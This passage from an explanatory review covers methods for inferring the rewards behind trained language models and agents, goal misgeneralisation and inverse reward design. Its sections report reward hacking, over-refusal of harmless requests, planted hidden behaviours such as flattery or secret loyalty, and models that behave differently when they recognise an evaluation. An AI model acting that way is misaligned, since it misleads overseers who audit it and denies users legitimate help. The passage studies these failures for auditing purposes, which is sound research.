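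The results were weaker on a second task, which used a helpfulness model as the true reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on pairs was 0.729, compared with 0.773 for toxicity, and the AUROC for single texts was 0.70, compared with 0.916. One likely reason is that the recovered reward is computed from the answer without the prompt. This is usually enough to judge toxicity, but helpfulness depends on what the user asked for. The retraining results cover only toxicity.

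### Does learning from mistakes help?

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, try to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of answers that the current reward ranks in the wrong order or scores nearly equally. They add a second reward term, train it only on these pairs, and require a larger gap between the two answers' scores.

They prove that requiring a larger gap shrinks the set of rewards that fit. The proof is correct for a weighted sum, but it doesn't follow that the reward is less ambiguous. Any weights that satisfied the old requirement also satisfy the new one when multiplied by a large enough number, so the larger gap excludes small weights but no ranking of the answers.

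In their experiments on Pythia-410M, the best classifier was not the reward closest to the true one. They measured closeness with a version of the STARC distance:

| Method | F1 score | Distance from the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Difficult pairs chosen with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Difficult pairs chosen without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

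According to the text, the version without labels had the lowest distance, but in the table its distance is higher than the standard method's. Using toxicity labels gave the closest match to the true reward, which adds to the suspicion that labels provide information the policy does not.

Patel and colleagues also retrained a 360-million-parameter model. About 6% of its answers were toxic after training on their reward, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

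### Picking out the tuned model's answer

Beigi and colleagues train their reward network on a multiple-choice task. For each prompt, the network scores one answer from the tuned model and K answers from the baseline, shuffled together, and has to find the tuned model's. If candidate i is the right one, the probability of drawing this set of answers is π(yᵢ|x) times the baseline probabilities of all the others. Dividing by the baseline probabilities of the whole set leaves

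π(yᵢ|x) / π₀(yᵢ|x) = exp(R(x,yᵢ)/β) / Z(x)

Every candidate answers the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same for all of them and cancels. Writing r for R/β, the probability that candidate i came from the tuned model is

P(i) = exp(r(x,yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x,yⱼ))

The loss is −log P for the correct candidate, averaged over prompts. Cancelling Z(x) avoids a sum over every answer the model could write. With K = 1, the formula is the same as Bou and colleagues' with α = 1. For one polite and one rude answer in the earlier example, it gives a probability of 6/7 that the polite one came from the tuned model.

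Beigi and colleagues leave β out of these equations, so their network learns the reward divided by β. The division doesn't affect rankings, but it matters for retraining. In the example, the gap in r is 1.79, and training the baseline on r with a penalty strength of 1 gives the polite answer 40% of the time, as it should. If the original β was 0.1 and the experimenter retrains on r with a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the polite answer rise to almost 7 million to 1. To avoid this, the experimenter has to multiply r by 0.1 or set the penalty strength to 1.

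The main experiments used Llama-2-7B as the baseline and each of five existing reward models in turn as the true reward. The network had 98 million parameters and learned from comparisons on 50,000 prompts, with K = 4. The learned reward's rank correlation with the true reward ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the figure given in the paper's introduction is at least 0.89 for all five. The two rewards agreed on 84% to 88% of answer pairs.

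The lowest correlation was for ArmoRM, a reward model that combines several objectives. A reward with several parts may well be harder to recover, though one case is weak evidence. With 5,000 comparisons, the correlation for one of the reward models was 0.79 instead of 0.89, and using more than 50,000 brought almost no further gain. A larger network didn't help either.

For the round-trip test, Beigi and colleagues trained the baseline on each recovered reward and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with the tuned model's answers. The retrained models won 46% to 49% of the comparisons. A further comparison included two methods that copy the tuned model without recovering a separate reward:

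| Model | Divergence from the tuned model | Average true reward | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation of the tuned model's answers | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, which is 94% of the way to the tuned model's 4.55. The paper reports 96% to 99%. The divergence from the tuned model fell by only about half. These divergences are also imprecise, because the error ranges in the results for the five reward models are about as large as the values.

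Half the original divergence can still be large. The figures are probably averages per token, because two models only 0.046 apart over whole answers could not have a win rate as low as 18.2%. At 0.024 per token, the divergence adds up to 4.8 over a 200-token answer. Someone who could see both models' probabilities could then typically tell which one wrote the answer with odds of about 120 to 1. The retrained model is still a different policy, even though GPT-4 rates its answers nearly as highly.

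Direct preference optimisation came closer on every measure. It uses the log-ratio as the reward and trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward network. Its success shows that reproducing the tuned model's behaviour doesn't require an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues accept the small loss in performance because they want a reward network whose parts they can examine.

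### Breaking the reward into features

The last layer of Beigi and colleagues' network is linear, so the reward is w·h plus a constant, where h is the network's internal representation of a prompt and its answer. A sparse autoencoder then approximates h as a sum of a few active features, each with its own direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ. Substituting this into the reward gives

R ≈ Σ ωᵢfᵢ + c, with ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

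No designer chose the weights ωᵢ, so there are no original values to compare them with. To find out what a feature means, the researchers collected the texts that activated it most and used a language model to describe what those texts had in common.

They then looked for features linked to reward hacking. They calculated each feature's average contribution to the reward over a set of known hacked answers, and flagged the feature if that contribution was positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that wrote needlessly long answers, this method flagged 22 features, including 8 for wordy elaboration, 6 for repetition and 5 for unnecessary caveats. For a model that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, mostly refusal phrases and hedging.

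The total contribution of the flagged features separated hacked answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward score. The abstract claims precision above 90%, but the detection results don't include a precision figure.

Training against the flagged features also changed behaviour. The best of the four repair methods subtracts the flagged features' contribution from the reward. In one test, this method reduced the proxy reward's excess over the true reward from 1.86 to 0.41. In another, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. Because the method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of reward hacking, it is better suited to repairing a known problem than to discovering a new one.

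### How the three approaches compare

| | Joselowitz and colleagues | Bou and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 70 and 410 million parameters | 70 million to 8 billion | Mainly 7 billion |
| True reward | Toxicity classifier | Toxicity classifier, helpfulness model | Five reward models |
| Answers compared | Non-toxic tuned against toxic baseline | Any tuned against any baseline | One tuned against four baseline |
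| Recovered reward | One linear layer | A distribution over linear weights | A separate network |
| Agreement with the truth | Same verdict as the true reward on 72% of texts (410M) | AUROC of 0.83 (1B) and 0.92 (8B) for toxicity | Rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Retraining | Toxicity about as low as the original's | Similar toxicity after round two, hacking after round one | 94% of the gain in true reward |

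The studies measure agreement too differently for their results to be ranked. Beigi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence, since they tried five rewards and compared scores directly. Bou and colleagues' failed first round is just as informative, because it shows that a reward can classify answers well and still be unsafe to train on.

None of the three studies tests whether the method can recover a designer's weights. Each true reward was a single network that scored a finished answer. Most of the evidence from Joselowitz and colleagues and from Bou and colleagues concerns toxicity, which is often visible in a few words. A more direct test would be to train a model on, say, 0.7 times a politeness score plus 0.3 times a brevity score, give the inverse method both scores as features, and check whether it returns 0.7 and 0.3. The identity suggests this should be possible if the two scores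 vary separately among answers to the same prompt.

### Agents and reasoning models

The identity becomes harder to use when a model acts over several turns. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, derive the version for an agent that uses tools or talks to a user:

r(s,a) = β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) + V(s) − E[V(s′)]

V is the value of a situation, including the penalty for leaving the baseline. The V terms cancel over an episode, as in potential shaping, when the outcome of every action is certain, but not when a tool or user replies unpredictably. Suppose an agent earns 1 if a flight booking succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the booking site fails at random half the time. The agent writes the same tokens either way, so the log-ratio is the same even though the reward differs.

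The log-ratio exactly measures the advantage, which is how much the value of an action exceeds the value of the situation in which the agent takes it. The advantage is useful for judging decisions because it leaves out luck, but it is not the reward that the designer wrote. An observer can't convert one into the other without the value function.

Oh and colleagues ran a small test with a known baseline and goal. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 200 steps on two puzzle games, Sokoban and FrozenLake. Moves always work in Sokoban, while in FrozenLake the intended move succeeds 80% of the time. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and selected one by its average log-ratio to the baseline. In Sokoban, the selected attempt succeeded every time. When they replaced the true baseline with an earlier version of the model, the selected attempt succeeded only 4.1 percentage points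 more often than a random one.

The Sokoban results therefore depend heavily on having the right baseline, which developers often do not release. Averaging the parameters of the earlier version and the finished model recovered about 60% of the lost performance. In FrozenLake, all the baselines gave similar improvements, but the selected attempts were much worse than the best available. The test shows that the log-ratio can rank whole attempts by success, which is easier than recovering the reward for each step.

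They also applied the log-ratio to public models with up to 14 billion parameters, whose training rewards they did not know. They assumed that these models were close to the best policy for their training objective, and acknowledged that this can hardly be tested without the training details.

For reasoning models, *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for each token from an expert's written solutions, without access to the expert model or its reward. It aims to learn both a reward of the same general form as the original and a policy that does well on it. The paper argues that such a reward would be useful because developers could combine it with others, such as one that favours shorter reasoning. But without a baseline, as with the polite and rude answers, it is hard to separate what the reward encouraged from what the expert already tended to write.

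More capable models may also violate an assumption behind all these methods, that a model answers the auditor's prompts as it would answer anyone else's. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual conditions for identifying a reward fail if a model can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. The sampled answers would then show only how the reward shapes behaviour under evaluation, and collecting more of them in the same way would not help.

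## When the training reward is unknown or is not what the designer intended

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, so at best it finds the objective the agent pursues. Experiments with known rewards compare the inferred reward with the training reward, which assumes that the agent learned to pursue the training reward. The training reward may also differ from the one the designer intended.

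The delivery robot's intended reward, written reward and effective objective can all differ. Suppose the designer wants the robot to deliver promptly, stay dry and keep off ice, but writes a penalty of 1 per step and 10 per puddle and forgets about ice. On the training maps, every puddle happens to lie on cobblestones. The robot's camera detects cobblestones more easily than water, so the robot learns to avoid cobblestones. The intended reward then penalizes steps, puddles and ice, the written reward penalizes steps and puddles, and the effective objective penalizes steps and cobblestones. A method that recovers a penalty for cobblestones describes the robot correctly, but its result would be judged wrong if compared with the written weights.

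### A well-trained agent with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. It was always at the far right end of the training levels, and the trained agent reached it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different goal. It differs from reward hacking because the agent scored badly on a correctly written reward.

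The training scores could not have revealed the problem because, as *CoinRun* (2023) points out, "get the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent rewards on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues compare this with the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. The learning algorithm had to select between the same rewards as an observer of the finished agent would, and it selected the easier one.

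More varied training helps. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing what training optimises. If one level in 1,000 separates the coin from the end, ignoring the coin barely lowers the average reward but greatly lowers the reward on that level. The paper proves that an agent that nearly maximises average reward can misgeneralise in this way, while one that nearly minimises its worst expected shortfall cannot. In grid worlds, existing methods based on shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

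A round-trip test could easily miss the problem. Suppose an observer watches the CoinRun agent on training levels and recovers the coin reward. A new agent trained on that reward, on the same levels, gets the same training as the original, so it will probably also learn to run right. The two agents would then match even on levels where the coin has moved, and the test would seem to confirm a reward that neither agent pursues. The new agent will also match if the observer recovers "go right" instead. To tell the two rewards apart, the observer has to train the new agent on levels with moved coins. If trained on the coin reward, it should learn to collect the coin on those levels, while the original runs past it.

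An agent's effective objective can also reflect earlier rewards. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, 96 of them on one goal and then another. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score and assumed that the agent's choices depended on the difference between the two scores. The scores predicted the more frequent choice for 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never been trained to choose between.

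Values learned in the first stage often survived the second. In Brown and Young's model of this effect, training raises the values of a goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. If that level is 1 and all features are equally noticeable, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red ring, "red" already supplies 0.5, so training adds 0.25 to each feature, raising "red" to 0.75 and "ring" to 0.25. The agent then prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest reward was for finding a ring.

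In practice, agents notice some features more readily than others, and it is hard to predict which one they will follow. Shape usually influenced Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams trained image-processing networks with PPO.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

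*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring the reward a designer intended when the written reward may differ from it. The method needs the written reward and a model of the environment the designer wrote it for, so a policy or a record of behaviour alone is not enough.

They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended reward. Let v be the written weights, w the intended weights, and μ(v) the feature expectations of an agent that follows v in the training environment. The probability of writing v is then

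P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·μ(v))

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over intended rewards:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·μ(v)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp(β w·μ(v′)) dv′

The integral runs over every reward v′ that the designer might have written. It prevents the method from favouring weights that give all behaviour a high reward, but it is very hard to compute, because each v′ requires solving a planning problem to find μ(v′). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of written rewards. The other replaces Z(w) with an integral over trajectories, which turns the problem into maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In this second version, the robot computes how it would behave under the written reward in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations, and infers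 a reward from them.

The written numbers therefore affect the inference only through the behaviour they lead to. Suppose the delivery robot always takes the best route on its first map, β is 1, and half of the rewards the designer might have written lead to each route. The designer writes a puddle penalty of 10, which leads to the detour. For an intended penalty of w, the likelihood is proportional to 1/(1 + exp(3 − 2w)). This is 0.73 at w = 2 and almost 1 at w = 10, so the written 10 raises the odds of an intended 10 over an intended 2 by a factor of only about 1.4. A written 2 would have had the same effect, because it also leads to the detour. That seems too cautious, since a designer who writes 10 instead of 2 probably has a reason for choosing the larger number.

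The caution is more useful for things missing from the training environment. The first map has no ice, so every weight on ice leads to the same behaviour there, and the written reward provides no evidence about ice. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive into it.

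### Planning for the worst case

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava can still enter it if it maximises expected reward, because it then behaves as if the average of the distribution were the true reward. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, a short route has 4 steps and one icy square, and a dry route has 9 steps. If the penalty for ice is equally likely to be −3, 0 or 8, it averages 1.67. The icy route's expected penalty is then 5.67, compared with 9 for the dry route, so the robot crosses the ice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the trajectory with the best result under the worst sampled weights. This raises the icy route's penalty to 12, so the robot takes the dry route.

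They compared choosing the worst weights once for a whole trajectory with choosing them separately at each step. Choosing them at each step was much more robust, because no single sample had to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks safest. Measuring rewards relative to the average features seen in training worked best.

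The main experiment used grid worlds with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 5% lava in testing. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava. In one condition, the robot had an indicator for lava, but the training map contained no lava. In the other, two sensors agreed during training, but in testing lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often in both conditions than the robot that took its reward literally.

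A harder version of the experiment replaced the terrain indicators with 50 noisy measurements of each square. Inverse reward design still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of the raw measurements. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. For inverse reward design, the difficulty was that the behaviour it used as evidence now depended on the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements. The inference therefore had to both find weights that matched this behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

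These results don't show how much the inference contributed, because a robot that avoided all unfamiliar squares might have done as well. Counting lava squares also doesn't penalise a robot for avoiding unfamiliar squares that are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also needs the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the available features, and its model of the designer leaves out systematic mistakes.

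### Asking the designer to choose

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reduces uncertainty about the intended reward by asking the designer questions. In one example, Alice wants a program to buy flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight from the training list, a $7 nonstop one, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The method then asks her to choose between two rewards, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the $7 one, but her choice of the second reward shows that she prefers to avoid overnight flights, which the choice of the $7 flight could not show.

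The program selects the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Subtracting the second term penalizes questions that Alice would answer almost at random. She answers by choosing from a short list of rewards or by setting the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed.

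Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping with 20 features and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured the value lost in new environments when an agent planned with the average inferred reward. Randomly chosen short lists did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and actively chosen ones did better still. Questions about linear rewards were also enough to infer a true reward that included interactions between features. When the inference used a linear model for a true reward that was not linear, the distribution over rewards became narrow, but the agent still did badly in new environments.

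The designers were simulated, and the program had both the formula that produced their answers and their accuracy. Real people may be less predictable. The method also cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so questions about the first map, which has no ice, cannot reveal the weight the designer gives ice. The designer has to see a situation in which the possible rewards differ. For the coin game, *CoinRun* describes an agent that shows a person two possible winning conditions and learns from a single choice which reward is meant.

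Neither version of inverse reward design shows what a trained agent pursues. In CoinRun, the written reward was already correct, and learning more about what the designer wanted would not have shown that the agent had learned to move right rather than go to the coin.

### Language models with unknown rewards

Outsiders who study a commercial language model usually have neither the written reward nor the training environment. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* approaches such models with a formula that psychologists developed for polite speech. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from 1 to 5 stars. The language model chooses one of eight descriptions, made up of four words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The formula for choosing description u when the true rating is s is

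P(u | s) ∝ exp(α(ω_inf U_inf + ω_soc U_soc + ω_pre U_pre))

U_inf is high if a listener could infer the true rating from the description, and U_soc is high if the listener would infer a pleasant one. U_pre is high if the description makes the speaker seem to have a particular mixture, φ, of honesty and kindness, where φ = 1 is pure honesty. The researchers infer φ, α and the three weights from the model's choices. In effect, this is inverse reinforcement learning for a single decision with three features chosen in advance.

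They applied it to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025, with no, low or medium reasoning effort. Reasoning models projected more honesty, with φ higher by 0.23 at low effort and 0.21 at medium. However, the models without reasoning were different releases from those with it, such as GPT-4o against o4-mini, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Telling a model to be informative or to make someone feel good shifted its inferred values in the expected directions, and by more than the same instructions had shifted people's.

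The researchers also trained eight open models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of preference data and two training methods. The inferred values changed most in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to matter more than the data or the method, which fits Brown and Young's finding that the effects of earlier training persist.

The researchers had no original weights to compare with, so they relied on indirect checks. On held-out answers, the fitted values gave a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for values drawn at random. Random values are a weak baseline, and if the errors are differences in probability, 0.03 corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points per description. The prompted goals provided another rough check, because the researchers knew which way each should push the weights. They also cite other studies that found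 rapid change early in training and a lasting influence of the base model.

A stricter check was possible because four of the eight open models were trained against a known reward model, ArmoRM. Scoring the eight descriptions with ArmoRM would show whether the inferred trade-off resembles the one that training rewarded.

### Checks that remain without an answer key

If a recovered reward predicts the agent's choices on held-out data, it captures regularities in those choices. But this test cannot distinguish between rewards that fit equally well in the sampled situations. For example, "get the coin" would pass on ordinary CoinRun levels, no matter how many were tested.

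Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that an agent can be unpredictable in a new environment even when its goal is known. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects on its training patients. Doctors plan to add a drug that gives every patient the same blood pressure. Among the 40% of training patients who already have that blood pressure, treatment B always works and treatment A works half the time, which adds 0.2 to B's advantage across the whole population. An observer cannot tell from the data what the system expects for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure, and this group could shift the difference by up to 0.6 either way. The system may therefore rate B anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than A, so the observer cannot rule out either choice.

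Recovering the system's reward perfectly would not remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the system's beliefs. Observing the system in more environments reduces it. Bellot and colleagues show that no prediction is possible if the system pursues an internal goal whose relation to the measured outcome is unknown.

Researchers can also plant an objective and see whether an auditor finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI auditor could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool did far better on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it than on models trained on example conversations. Success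 on planted behaviours may therefore not carry over to behaviours that arise in other ways. The benchmark tests whether an auditor can name a behaviour, which is easier than recovering reward weights.

Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods can fail for different reasons. Two inverse methods that both assume a Boltzmann-rational agent may share an error. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves in a grid world with information decoded from its internal activity. In one test, the grid contained a useless key. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. The model's actions were broadly consistent with a rough map of the grid found in its internal activity, so some moves that seem to reflect the wrong goal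 may instead reflect errors about where things are. Someone who saw only the moves might infer a small reward for keys.

### Can an audit rely on behaviour?

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that an auditor who wants to understand an agent's motives needs the inferred preferences to be accurate. Bou and colleagues argue that audits should look for the objective behind a model's outputs, because checking outputs can miss problems that appear only outside the training distribution. Beigi and colleagues use a recovered reward to look for reward hacking after training. CoinRun supports the argument for looking for the objective, since neither the written reward nor the training scores showed what the agent would do when the coin moved.

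Arghal and colleagues doubt that behaviour is enough to identify an agent's goal. An agent that fails at a task because it lacks the ability may appear to lack the goal. A system with a bad goal may also behave well during an evaluation because doing so serves that goal. They accept that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent behaves optimally in all of them, but they think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also supports this doubt, since it shows that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

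The objection is strongest against claims to have found an agent's one true objective. A more modest claim is that a reward predicts an agent's choices across a stated range of situations. Researchers can test this claim by observing the agent's behaviour, and it would be enough for many audits, though not for audits of a model that recognises the tests.

Looking inside the agent helps with that problem but does not yet solve it. The CoinRun agent's network had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. An auditor who had inferred the goal from the internal estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop.
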